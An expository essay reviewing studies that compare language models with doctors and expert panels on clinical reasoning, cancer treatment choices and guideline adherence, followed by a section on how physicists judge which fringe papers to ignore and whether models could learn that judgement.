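Psychologists use "script" to mean the linked knowledge of an illness, its signs and its treatment that a doctor calls to mind on meeting a patient. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, explain how to write questions that probe this knowledge. Each question gives a short case, a hypothesis and a new fact. The test-taker rates how the fact changes the hypothesis on a scale from −2 to +2. A positive number means the fact makes the hypothesis more likely, a negative number means less likely, and 0 means it makes no difference. Fournier and colleagues stress that 0 is a definite judgement, not a way of saying "I don't know". Novices find this judgement hard to make because it takes experience to be sure that a finding is irrelevant.

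In *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018) give the example of a 63-year-old woman who arrives in the emergency department with weakness on her left side. The doctor suspects a stroke, then learns that she uses a vaginal oestrogen cream once a day. Oestrogen tablets can raise the risk of stroke, which might suggest an answer of +1. But very little of the cream reaches the bloodstream, which suggests 0.

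To score the test, its designers first have a panel of experienced doctors take it individually. An answer's credit is the number of panel members who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. Here is how that would work for the stroke question with an invented panel of ten.

| Answer | Panel members who chose it | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (ruled out, or almost) | 0 | 0 |
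| −1 (less likely) | 1 | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| 0 (no change) | 5 | 5/5 = 1 |
| +1 (more likely) | 4 | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| +2 (certain, or almost) | 0 | 0 |

Someone who thinks the cream matters slightly loses a fifth of the mark, while someone who thinks it settles the diagnosis gets nothing. The final score is the average mark across all questions, as a percentage.

Even experts do not score 100% on such a test. If we marked the ten panel members on this question by their own key, they would average (5 × 1 + 4 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2)/10, or 0.84. *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009) reports results from a real test for cancer specialists. Medical students averaged 51.6%, residents (doctors training in the specialty) 71.2% and qualified specialists 76.7%. A score in the high sixties is therefore much better on this kind of test than on an ordinary exam.

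In this test, questions that produce some disagreement among experts are better at separating experienced doctors from beginners than questions on which all the experts agree. Examiners would normally throw out a question on which experts disagree. If the panel is too divided, though, the question mostly adds noise.

### Ten models and 750 questions

Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and colleagues published their results for language models in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025. They gathered 750 questions from ten collections covering several countries and specialties. Nine of the collections had never been public, so the models were less likely to have seen the answers in training. They compared the models' results with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians, who are fully trained.

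The PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* lists scores for five of the ten models. An earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, covered only four models, two of which are not among those five.

| Model | Score | Published |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 67.8% | *NEJM AI*, 2025 |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 63.9% | *NEJM AI*, 2025 |
| Anthropic Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.8% | Preprint, February 2025 |
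| OpenAI o1-preview | 58.2% | *NEJM AI*, 2025 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5% | *NEJM AI*, 2025 |
| Google Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.4% | Preprint, February 2025 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% | *NEJM AI*, 2025 |

The models matched or beat the students on several of the component tests, but none reached the level of senior residents or attending physicians. The models usually do far better on multiple-choice medical exams.

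McCoy and colleagues also looked at which numbers the models chose, and reported that the models were "disproportionately favoring extreme belief shifts" and failed to recognise when new information should change nothing. McCoy told The Gateway, the university's student newspaper, that about 30% of the questions contained an irrelevant fact (*Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*). The models treated such facts as significant about 90% of the time.

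This was worst in reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. According to the University of Alberta's *Doctors still outperform AI in clinical reasoning, study shows* (2025), some changes meant to improve reasoning had made overconfidence worse. That does not explain every result, because o3 is a reasoning model and scored highest. But three other reasoning models, o1-preview, R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, scored below GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model.

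Training on textbooks and exam questions might explain these errors. A textbook lists the findings that point towards a disease but rarely the many that don't, and the details in an exam question are usually there for a reason. A model that had learned from such text might treat every fact it is given as relevant. The study did not test this explanation, and post-training that rewards confident answers could have the same effect. The scores also don't show whether the models lacked the relevant knowledge. A model might be able to explain that little oestrogen from a cream reaches the blood and still choose +1 when the question mentions both the cream and a stroke.

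### Tests of newer models

*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a related skill in twelve newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models judged how urgently people with various symptoms needed care, choosing among four answers that ranged from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately. Groups of five emergency physicians independently judged most of the cases and disagreed on 217 of them. On those 217, no model matched the distribution of the physicians' answers, and the models' answers were generally more concentrated on one option.

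This looks like the overconfidence McCoy found, but the comparison between models and doctors is not quite fair. The researchers asked each model the same question five times, which is more like asking one doctor five times than asking five doctors once. One doctor's answers would probably also be more consistent than a group's.

The cases on which physicians agreed better show whether models use what they know. When Claude Opus 4.7 had to pick one of the four options, its choice was not urgent enough in 7.1% of these cases. When it replied in ordinary conversation, and another model classified the urgency of its advice, the figure was 25.6%. GPT-5.4's figure rose from 8.5% to 17.8%. So both models could often recognise urgency that their conversational advice understated.

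In a 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open*, researchers gave 21 models the facts of 29 published cases in stages, starting with the patient's age, sex and symptoms. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, reports in its announcement, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, that every model named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once it had all the information. But at the early stage, when a doctor would list the possible diagnoses to investigate, every model failed to produce an appropriate list more than 80% of the time. Newer models generally scored higher overall. Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for first at 78%, while the older Gemini 1.5 Flash came last at 64%. Medical students graded the answers, which is a weakness in a study of expert judgement.

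### Seventy specialists vote on breast cancer

Every two years, breast cancer specialists meet at the St. Gallen conference to vote on treatment questions that clinical trials have not settled. *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* (Oseledchyk, Weber and Kasenda, 2026) compared the votes from March 2025 with the answers of four models. Between 61 and 69 of the panel's 70 members voted on each of the 81 questions. In August and September 2025, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Gemini Flash 2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 each question once, and told them to use only evidence published before the conference.

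The four models chose the panel's most popular answer 54% to 64% of the time, averaging 58.6%, compared with 29.8% for random guessing. On the 66 questions with at least three options, they chose one of the panel's two most popular answers 77% to 89% of the time. On yes-or-no questions, they agreed with the panel 65% of the time, which was not clearly better than chance.

Agreement depended heavily on how united the panel was. Oseledchyk and colleagues measured unity with a score that allows for the number of options:

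consensus = 100 × (share of votes for the most popular option − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here k is the number of options. If 70% of the panel choose one of four options, the consensus score is 100 × (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75, or 60. A score of 0 means the votes were evenly split, and 100 means they were unanimous. Each extra point multiplied the odds of a model agreeing with the panel by about 1.04, so 25 extra points multiplied them by about 2.7. Models agreed with the panel less than half the time when consensus was weak, and 75% to 100% of the time when it was nearly unanimous.

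Oseledchyk and colleagues conclude that models amplify the prevailing evidence and perform poorly when it is contested. But some of this pattern is arithmetic. With four options and a consensus score of 20, the most popular option gets 40% of the votes, so a randomly chosen panel specialist would also disagree with it 60% of the time. A fairer test would be whether the models matched the most popular answer less often than individual panel members did.

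The researchers' review of the disagreements is more revealing than the percentages. On 40 of the 81 questions, at most two of the four models matched the panel. Oseledchyk, a breast cancer oncologist, read the models' reasons for these answers and sorted the questions into three groups:

- On 18, the models had made an error or missed important evidence.
- On 14, their answer was a defensible alternative.
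- On 8, they had raised a point that the panel had underweighted.

By this count, the models' position was acceptable or better in 22 of the 40 disputes, but the errors were serious. In one case, models recommended an immunotherapy after surgery because it works before surgery, although trials of its use after surgery had failed. Nine errors concerned CDK4/6 inhibitors, drugs that slow the division of cancer cells. In seven scenarios, no model mentioned NATALEE, a major trial of one of these drugs. One model had used its data correctly on other questions, so at least that model could find the evidence but failed to apply it. Oseledchyk and colleagues also found models relying on guidelines without examining the evidence behind them. This is the closest the study comes to showing a model following the written account where a specialist would look further.

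The models' positive contributions included suggesting hormone treatment instead of chemotherapy before surgery for two patients with slow-growing tumours, and warning that the evidence from one trial was weak. On another question, all four models used the cancer's stage after initial treatment to judge whether a patient qualified for a drug, although the main trials had used the stage before treatment. Oseledchyk counted this answer as a positive contribution because it raised a reasonable case for treating the patient less, but another oncologist might have called it a mistake. Because there was only one reviewer, the numbers in each group are rough.

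### Two studies in which models did better

In *Science* in April 2026, Brodeur and colleagues compared a model from OpenAI's o1 series with physicians on several kinds of diagnostic problem. Their most realistic experiment used the records of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. According to *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026), the model and attending physicians each gave a second opinion at three points: on arrival, after the first contact with a doctor, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Two other doctors judged the opinions without knowing which came from the model.

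The model matched or beat both physicians at every stage. Its lead was widest when patients arrived, with 67.1% of its diagnoses correct compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026). It was right about nine more of the 76 patients than the better physician was. Brodeur told Digital Health Insights that the gap closed as more information became available.

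This is compatible with the finding that models do badly when they have little information, because doctors also find it hard to diagnose a patient from a few facts. A model's list of possible diagnoses can fall short of a fixed standard and still be better than a doctor's.

It is harder to reconcile with the script concordance results, where o1-preview scored only 58.2%. But that test requires a model to judge how far a single fact should move a single hypothesis, while the other task requires the best diagnosis given everything in the record. A model could overreact to individual facts and still reach the right diagnosis if most of the evidence pointed that way, so a low script concordance score may not mean that it will diagnose patients badly.

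The emergency study also has limits. The model read notes that clinicians had already written and did not have to examine patients. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Narang that models are poor at gathering information from many sources, which is a large part of diagnosis. Emergency doctors also spend much of their effort deciding who needs treatment first and where to send them, which a test of second opinions on diagnosis doesn't measure. In the critique *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd calls the emergency experiment well engineered but argues that the scoring in another part of the study rewarded long lists.

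The second study, *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026), examined disagreements between models and a panel of specialists, using records from a large public hospital in Johannesburg. Pairs of specialists agreed on a diagnosis for each of 300 patients, and the researchers compared these diagnoses with those of ten models. They then picked 20 cases in which the models disagreed most with the specialists and had their most senior physicians diagnose those patients again.

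Three model judges scored everyone's answers from 1 to 5 against the senior physicians' diagnoses. The original specialists averaged 2.57, and the ten models averaged 2.93. Nine models outscored the specialists, with GPT-5.1 highest at 3.29, but only GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro did so by a statistically significant margin.

Bassett and colleagues chose these cases because the models and specialists disagreed, so the results don't show who is better in general. If specialists make occasional mistakes that the models don't share, those mistakes will appear in cases like these. The senior physicians could also see both sides' diagnoses before deciding, and a persuasive answer from a model may have influenced them. Even so, the study shows that when the models all seem to make the same error, the error can be the panel's.

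The same study shows why everyday practice shouldn't be treated as the ideal. The researchers also scored the diagnoses that the hospital's doctors had recorded during the patients' stay against the specialists' diagnoses in all 300 cases. The ward diagnoses averaged 2.50, below every model (2.87 to 3.35). The ward doctors were busy and often had incomplete information, so these scores are weak evidence of their ability. But a model trained to imitate their recorded diagnoses would have learned from answers worse than its own.

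### How far to trust a panel

A well-known flaw of the script concordance test is that people can score well above chance by answering 0 ("no change") to every question. Lubarsky and colleagues calculated that doing so on three real tests would score 52.2%, 53.2% and 51.7%, compared with 36% to 43% for random guessing. In radiation oncology, this was slightly higher than the average medical student's score. The strategy works because "no change" was the panel's most common answer on about a quarter of the questions, and because an answer in the middle of the scale earns partial credit on many others.

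If the strategy does about as well on McCoy's questions, then Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, at 52.1%, did no better than someone who used it without reading them. The flaw can't have inflated the models' scores much, since it rewards the answer they avoided. But it may exaggerate the gap between models and doctors, because the doctors and students in Lubarsky's data mostly avoided the ends of the scale. A model that answers +2 where the panel prefers +1 may understand the medicine and still lose most of the credit.

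Test designers could remove questions on which the panel favours 0. When Lubarsky and colleagues removed all of them from the radiation oncology test, the score for always answering 0 fell to 27.7%. But those are the questions that test whether someone can recognise an irrelevant fact, the task on which the models did worst.

Panels of any kind are also unreliable when they are small. Fournier and colleagues recommend at least 15 members for an important exam, whereas each Johannesburg diagnosis came from two specialists. When separate specialists there re-scored 30 of the models' diagnoses, their accuracy scores had a correlation of only 0.40 with the original panels' scores. A panel's answers might also depend on who its members are, since a test of how family doctors handle gynaecology could reasonably recruit either family doctors or gynaecologists.

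A larger panel gives a more stable answer, but not necessarily a more accurate one. Oseledchyk and colleagues note that specialists' votes can reflect their personal experience and links with drug companies. Scoring by popularity also penalises anyone ahead of the field, such as a doctor who has read a decisive new trial before colleagues have. Experience doesn't guarantee accuracy either, as Meehl found when he compared clinicians with formulas.

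How much we can learn from a model's disagreement with a panel therefore depends on how much the panel agrees. If nearly all the doctors think a fact is irrelevant and the model treats it as decisive, the model is probably wrong. McCoy's results are most worrying in cases like this. If the panel is evenly divided, disagreeing with its most popular answer is not evidence of error. For the many questions in between, someone has to examine the reasons on each side, as Oseledchyk did, or find a standard that does not depend on opinion, such as how long the patients lived.

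## Choosing treatment for liver cancer

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma treatment*, compared three models' advice with the treatment that 13,614 Korean patients received and how long they lived. When treatment matched the models' advice, patients with early cancer lived longer, but patients with advanced cancer died sooner. Although survival is an objective outcome, differences in the patients' health could explain both results, because doctors chose treatments partly by how ill each patient was. The results therefore don't establish that the models were right about early cancer and the doctors about advanced cancer.

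### What the models and the doctors chose

Hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver, usually develops in a liver that disease has already damaged. Doctors therefore have to treat the tumour without destroying too much of the liver that still works. They can cut the tumour out, destroy it with heat (radiofrequency ablation) or transplant a new liver. In chemoembolisation, they inject chemotherapy into the artery that feeds the tumour and then block the artery. They can also give drugs that act throughout the body, such as sorafenib, or only relieve symptoms (supportive care). Guidelines broadly recommend surgery, ablation or a transplant for stage A (early), chemoembolisation for stage B (intermediate) and drugs for stage C (advanced).

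The patients came from a national registry and were diagnosed between 2008 and 2020. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 each patient's recorded details and the guidelines in force at the time. They told each model to act as the attending physician and use these to pick the single best treatment. The study therefore tests how models apply guidelines they are given, and their default advice may differ.

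GPT-4o's advice matched the actual treatment for 31.1% of patients, Gemini's for 32.7% and Claude's for 26.8%. GPT-4o's advice matched the doctors' choice most often for chemoembolisation (43.9%) and supportive care (42.9%), and least often for transplants (9.7%) and lenvatinib, a newer drug (1.8%).

These low rates exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. In stage A, GPT-4o recommended surgery for 839 patients who had ablation, although both treatments aim to cure and the guidelines endorse both. These cases account for more than a quarter of its mismatches at this stage. It also recommended surgery for 843 patients who had chemoembolisation, which is a more serious difference. In stage C, it recommended sorafenib for 670 patients who received only supportive care and for 511 who had chemoembolisation.

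Yang and colleagues looked for what drove the choices by fitting decision trees, which predict a treatment from a series of questions about the patient. The stage of the cancer best predicted the choices of both doctors and models. For the doctors, the next most important features were the platelet count and a measure of how slowly the blood clots, both of which tend to worsen as the liver fails. For the models, they were features of the tumours, such as their size, their number and whether the cancer had grown into the portal vein. The models seem to have given laboratory results and liver function less weight than the doctors did, even though they were prompted to consider both. However, the trees show only which recorded features predict a choice, not the reasoning behind it.

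### How long the patients lived

Yang and colleagues used hazard ratios to compare survival. A ratio of 0.63 means that, at any given time, patients whose treatment matched the model's advice were dying at 63% of the rate of the other patients. A ratio above 1 means the patients whose treatment matched were dying faster. These are the results for GPT-4o.

| Stage | Patients | Treatment matched advice | Hazard ratio, unadjusted | Adjusted for clinical features | Weighted |
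|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (early) | 4,064 | 28% | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| B (intermediate) | 5,265 | 39% | 1.09 | 1.01 | – |
| C (advanced) | 4,285 | 24% | 2.27 | 1.65 | 1.51 |

The other two models showed the same pattern. After adjustment, the ratios for stage A were 0.90 with Gemini and 0.85 with Claude, and those for stage C were 1.59 and 1.48.

Patients whose treatment matched GPT-4o's advice differed from unmatched patients before treatment began. In stage A, the unmatched patients were about three years older on average and had weaker livers. In stage C, the unmatched patients had stronger livers, and 24% of them had cancer that had spread beyond the liver, compared with 62% of the matched patients.

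Suppose that surgery and chemoembolisation worked equally well in stage A. Surgeons would still operate mostly on patients whose livers could tolerate surgery, and those patients would live longer. If a model recommended surgery for nearly everyone, its advice would match the treatment the healthier patients received and would look good. In stage C, a model that recommended drugs or supportive care would match the treatment of patients who were too ill for anything else, and its advice would look harmful. Neither result would show whether the model's recommendations were better than the doctors' decisions.

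Yang and colleagues tried several ways to correct for this. The adjusted ratios come from a regression that accounts for recorded clinical features. The weighted ratios come from a method that gives more influence to patients whose treatment was unusual for someone like them. In its simplest form, if a patient's records suggest a one in four chance of receiving the treatment the model recommended, and the patient did receive it, that patient counts as four people. With suitable weights, the matched and unmatched groups become similar in age, liver function, tumour size and the other recorded features.

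The researchers also repeated the analysis using only patients who were still alive a year after treatment began, because some treatments can look better just because patients have to survive long enough to receive them. Separately, they split the patients by period of diagnosis. The pattern held in all of these tests.

However, the corrections made the differences much smaller. After weighting, the matched patients' death rate was 15% lower in stage A, down from 37% lower, and 51% higher in stage C, down from 127% higher. If the recorded differences between patients explain that much, unrecorded ones could explain some or all of the rest. The registry does not record where in the liver a tumour was or whether a surgeon could safely reach it, and it has little information on how frail patients were or what they wanted. It also records the treatment patients received, not the one doctors offered,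 so when a patient refused surgery, the case counts as a doctor disagreeing with the model.

Another check compared patients whose treatment matched the models' recommendation with others who received the same treatment. If the models were good at identifying who would benefit from a treatment, the matched patients should have outlived the typical patient who received it. They did not consistently do so, and for ablation in stage A they did about the same or worse. This suggests that the models' apparent success in early cancer came more from which patients get surgery than from good selection.

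In *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 30,000 liver cancer cases. Among patients at 12 Chinese hospitals, they estimated a median survival of 51 months for treatment that followed the model's advice, compared with 29 and 32 months for treatment that followed two sets of guidelines. They call this comparison hypothetical, and it is limited because doctors had already chosen the treatments.

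### Comparisons with tumour boards

Many hospitals decide difficult cancer cases at a tumour board, a meeting of surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and other specialists. Palzer, Genchev and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors*, gave two newer models the forms that doctors had submitted to a board in Aachen, Germany. On 50 cases of hepatocellular carcinoma, GPT-5.4's choices matched the board's 66% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6's matched 38% of the time, largely because Claude often recommended more tests before any treatment. The higher figure does not prove that models have improved since the Korean study, because the forms held more information than a registry and the treatment categories differed.

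The same researchers examined 50 cases of bile duct cancer, for which the board recommended surgery more readily than GPT-5.4 did. In four cases, the board chose surgery and GPT-5.4 did not. Surgeons removed the whole tumour in two of these patients, who are still alive. The other two turned out to be inoperable and have since died. Four patients are far too few to show who was right, but they do show that the board's readiness to operate had drawbacks as well as benefits.

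Models are also more likely to disagree with a board when the board itself is unsure, much as they disagreed most with breast cancer specialists where the specialists were divided. Jo, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, tested four models on 107 cases of bile duct and pancreatic cancer. All four models disagreed with the board in 17 cases. This was more likely when the board had recorded low confidence, though it did so in only seven cases. None of the 17 cases was among the 31 patients whose tumours surgeons could not remove. GPT-4o was also inconsistent, giving a different answer about 30% of the time when the researchers repeated a question.

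Yang and colleagues suggest that their models based their advice strictly on guidelines, while doctors adapted treatment to the patient. A small study of bowel, stomach and pancreatic cancer found less of a contrast. In *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026) loaded the guidelines into GPT-5.4 Thinking and asked it what treatment 30 patients should have after surgery. They ran each case three times and took the majority answer. The model and the hospital's tumour board each fully matched the German guidelines in 21 cases.

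Both matched the guidelines in 17 cases, so both departed from them in five. If their departures were unrelated, we would expect them to overlap in about 2.7 cases, and in five or more about 6% of the time. The evidence that they tended to depart in the same cases is therefore suggestive but weak. They may also have chosen different alternatives in the cases where both departed.

The model often departed from the guidelines on questions they leave open. Of its 14 major departures across all 90 runs, six were about whether to give further treatment or monitor the patient when the guidelines allowed either. It matched the guidelines in all ten patients with stage I cancer but in only half of the ten with stage II, where the choice depends more on individual risk. Some apparent departures from the textbook, by a model or a board, may just be cases where the textbook gives no definite answer.

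### Recognising a guideline and following it

Yang et al. and Krollmann et al. gave their models the guidelines. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Tan, Dai et al. (2026) tested eight models in conversation without supplying any guidelines. They extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines, then used DeepSeek-R1 to write a conversation for each recommendation in which a clinician gives that advice to a patient.

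In one task, the model read the whole conversation and had to pick out any clinical recommendations. In the other, the conversation stopped just before the clinician's recommendation, and the model wrote the next reply without further instructions. GPT-4o then judged whether the right recommendation appeared in the model's answer.

The models recognised between 71.1% and 89.6% of the recommendations but gave only 21.8% to 63.2% of them in their own replies. GPT-5 gave the largest share. It recognised 86.9% of the recommendations where a mistake could quickly cause death or severe harm, and gave 61.3% of them.

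Tan and colleagues describe this as a gap between knowing and doing. But the recognition task is much easier, because the advice is already in the conversation and a model could pick it out without having learned it beforehand. There can also be a good reason to leave the recommendation out of a single reply, such as needing to ask the patient a question first. The true gap may therefore be smaller.

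Even so, the low scores on the second task make it hard to argue that models only recite guidelines. They fit the earlier finding that models often recognised an emergency when choosing from a list but understated it in conversation. A model may follow a guideline closely when a researcher supplies it and asks for a decision, yet omit its advice when a patient asks for help. Omitting the advice doesn't bring the model closer to expert practice, since an expert who departs from a guideline usually has an alternative in mind.

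### Whether guidelines are the right standard

Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers rely too heavily on guidelines to train and test medical AI. Guidelines set general professional standards, and in American law, following one can help protect a doctor from a malpractice claim, though departing from one is not in itself malpractice. An answer based on a guideline may therefore be easy to defend even when another treatment would be better for the patient. Committees also take years to write guidelines and have to keep them simple enough for people to use, so guidelines can't cover every unusual patient or keep up with new evidence.

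Their main example is an 87-year-old woman with heart failure who had trouble keeping up with her pills. One of her drugs, diltiazem, had made her legs swell, and the furosemide she took for the swelling was worsening her potassium deficiency. Her doctor recognised this chain of side effects, replaced the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide. OpenEvidence, an AI service that bases its answers on guidelines and other authoritative documents, recommended more furosemide and two additional drugs. Two versions of ChatGPT for medical use also missed the chain. The example shows how guideline-based advice can fail but not how often, because Kaul and Khurshid chose a published case in which the doctor's plan had worked.

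Kaul and Khurshid also cite large studies that found doctors followed guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time. Some of these departures may reflect good judgement. In one study they cite, doctors followed guidelines less when treating their own relatives, which may mean they tailor treatment more when the patient matters most to them. But Kaul and Khurshid accept that other departures probably come from outdated training or ignorance.

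Some direct evidence suggests that doctors depart from guidelines partly out of ignorance. In *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2020) studied drugs that prevent strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat. They found that doctors followed the relevant guideline more closely after first mentioning it in their notes, so at least some earlier departures were probably not deliberate. Doctors still departed from it often. Whether stricter adherence would help depends on whether they knew something about their patients that the guideline left out. Meehl's work on prediction gives reason to doubt that they did, since people tend to see too many exceptions to a good rule.

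The answer probably varies with the patient. Tan and colleagues consider following guidelines a basic requirement for a medical model, because most guidelines cover common conditions and routine situations. But Abaluck, Agha and colleagues note in *Are Guidelines Worth Following?* (2025) that guidelines often don't cover complicated patients, and that trials usually exclude people at higher risk. Such patients are common. About a fifth of people on Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people, have at least five chronic conditions.

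Many liver cancer patients are complicated cases because they have a failing liver as well as a tumour. The Korean doctors' departures from the models' advice were related to the state of the patient's liver, as we would expect if the doctors were judging how much treatment each patient could tolerate. But a shared habit of excessive caution could produce the same pattern in early cancer. Some of the 843 patients who had chemoembolisation where GPT-4o recommended surgery might have survived surgery and lived longer, but we can't identify them from the registry.

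## How physicists decide which papers to ignore

Scientists receive far more papers than they can read, so they can't judge every claim by its evidence, regardless of who makes it, as they are supposed to. In *Rejecting knowledge claims inside and outside science*, Collins (2014) describes sending a group of physicists a paper from the fringe of their field to see how they choose. None chose to pursue it, and most of the reasons Collins lists have little to do with its argument. He thinks the physicists relied on tacit knowledge that outsiders can't get by reading. If he is right, a language model can't get it by reading either.

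### The paper and the replies

Gravitational waves are tiny ripples in space and time. Physicists look for them with detectors such as LIGO, in the United States, which send laser beams through a vacuum. In 2010, a physicist whom Collins calls John Clapham sent him a published paper arguing that such detectors could never work, because the waves would affect the light only if it travelled through a suitable material. Clapham worked at an established university, and a physicist in the field said of the paper, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper."

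In a working paper, *Rejecting Knowledge Claims* (2011), Collins describes emailing Clapham's paper to twelve gravitational-wave physicists and asking them to treat it as they would if a colleague had sent it. Ten replied, most of them senior. Two had heard of the journal, one had heard of Clapham, and none had heard of the paper or planned to study it further.

Collins drew eight reasons from their answers and his own knowledge of the field. The table lists each one alongside what a reader could learn about it from published text.

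| Reason for ignoring the paper | What published text shows |
|---|---|
| Training had directed their attention elsewhere | What physicists cite, but not what they glance at and put aside |
| The style seemed wrong | The wording, but not why it puts physicists off |
| They had never heard of the journal | How rarely mainstream papers cite it |
| They had never heard of the author | How rarely mainstream papers cite him |
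| They had never come across this paper or similar ones by him | His earlier papers, and whether anyone replied |
| He had achieved little in science | His publications, but not how much counts as enough |
| The paper and the journal drew on a small circle of authors who cited themselves and one another | The names and citations, which anyone can count |
| Attacks on relativity had passed their "sell-by date" | The experiments that support relativity, and where attacks on it now appear |

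Collins argues that outsiders could make little use of these clues. He hadn't heard of the journal either, but he didn't know whether a physicist should have. An experienced physicist from another field searched for Clapham online and saw no obvious warning signs. Even the number of self-citations is hard to interpret. One of the ten pointed out that Collins cited himself about as often as Clapham did.

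This is good evidence about human outsiders, who have read little of the field. It is weaker evidence about a system trained on most of what the field has published, because a journal's absence from thousands of mainstream papers is informative. Some of the physicists also used published evidence, with a few looking Clapham up online and others citing experiments showing that light travels at the same speed in every direction.

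The study also does not show where the physicists learned their standards. Collins asked them why they would ignore the paper, but not how they had come to think that way.

The experts were right in this case. LIGO detected gravitational waves in 2015, using the vacuum that Clapham said would prevent it. One success doesn't show that their way of choosing which papers to ignore is reliable. They knew it could fail, and one of them mentioned the risk of missing "an unknown Einstein".

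### Sorting papers by their words

Software detected some of these clues before modern language models existed. Physicists share most of their new papers on arXiv, a website where volunteer moderators check submissions but do not formally review them. *Automating the Horae* (Reyes-Galindo, 2016) describes two programs that arXiv's founder, the physicist Paul Ginsparg, wrote to help the moderators.

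One program sorted papers by subject. It counted the technical words in each paper and compared them with the words typical of each field. To Ginsparg's surprise, the papers that fitted no field were often fringe papers. The other program counted only the most common words, such as "and" and "that". It also picked out fringe papers, because people trained in physics use even these words in characteristic proportions. Ginsparg said the software caught some fringe papers that the moderators had missed.

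So at least some of the style that Collins calls tacit is in the text, even if no physicist could describe it. However, Reyes-Galindo gives no error rate for the programs, and because the programs learn partly from the moderators' decisions, they may reproduce the moderators' mistakes. The magazine Nautilus reports that arXiv's software flagged a paper on black holes by two students and a moderator then rejected it. According to Nautilus, a peer-reviewed journal later published the paper. Clapham, who wrote like a physicist, might have been harder to catch by style alone.

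Language models have since made a professional style easy to produce. In *On arXiv, an Influx of AI Slop Pits Surface Against Substance*, Singh (2025) reports that Ginsparg now considers the models "an existential threat to the entire enterprise". In October 2025, arXiv began to rely less on how a paper reads and more on prior vetting, requiring proof of peer review for review articles and position papers in computer science.

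### Knowledge that spreads by talking

Collins and Thorne use the fringe paper to argue that language models lack physicists' sense of what to take seriously. They say physicists learn this during a long apprenticeship, mostly by talking with other experts in small groups that outsiders can't join. They count emails between people who already know one another as part of this talk. New ideas also begin there, and most are abandoned before anyone publishes them. A model trained on published text gets the remaining ideas but little of the discussion that led physicists to abandon the others.

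The early gas laser shows how this could matter. Scientists who tried to build one from the circuit diagram failed, while those who copied a successful group's layout could succeed even before it was widely known why the layout worked. A model trained at that time on everything in print would have learned the diagram but not the layout.

The reason eventually appeared in print, so a model can learn it now. Collins and Thorne accept this, but they expect laboratories to keep producing new knowledge of the same kind, which would leave models always behind. They concede that a model might also "stumble on" the physicists' standards in written sources, but they object that a statistical measure of what physicists usually discuss would rule out radical new ideas along with those of cranks.

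Physicists partly remedy this by sometimes giving a strange idea a hearing because they respect the person behind it. Joseph Weber, whose rejected claims to have detected gravitational waves started the search for them, twice got other scientists to examine later claims that they would otherwise have ignored. But reputations also leave written traces, and even Weber's did not stop the field from ignoring his 1996 paper.

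Collins himself is the best evidence that conversation can teach a great deal without formal training. He is not a physicist, but after decades among gravitational-wave researchers he has twice passed as one in tests that compare people's answers to questions. His case doesn't show how much a model could learn from the writing alone.

### What researchers have asked models to do

No one seems to have published the results of giving a language model Clapham's paper, or of asking one to sort fringe physics papers from mainstream ones, so the central claim about models is untested.

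Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, came closest to testing whether a model can sort papers this way. They gave GPT-5.1 ten papers on gravitational waves from viXra, an alternative to arXiv that accepts almost anything. But they told the model to treat the papers as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work, which ruled out any sorting. Two physicists marked answers to six questions, each on a scale of 0 to 10. They gave the model with the viXra papers 0 to 2, and ordinary GPT-5.1 6 to 10. The ordinary version clearly favoured mainstream science, but the questions were basic, such as whether gravitational waves exist.

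In a harder task, the same researchers asked several models to write a journal article about an invented LIGO detection of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of ten. Only one or two models flagged that a neutron star can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. None flagged that LIGO could not have identified such a heavy black hole, because the signal's frequency would be too low for its search. Recognizing the frequency problem takes familiarity with the detector, but the neutron star limit is standard astronomy. The models may well have had this information and failed to flag the error because they were told to write up the finding.

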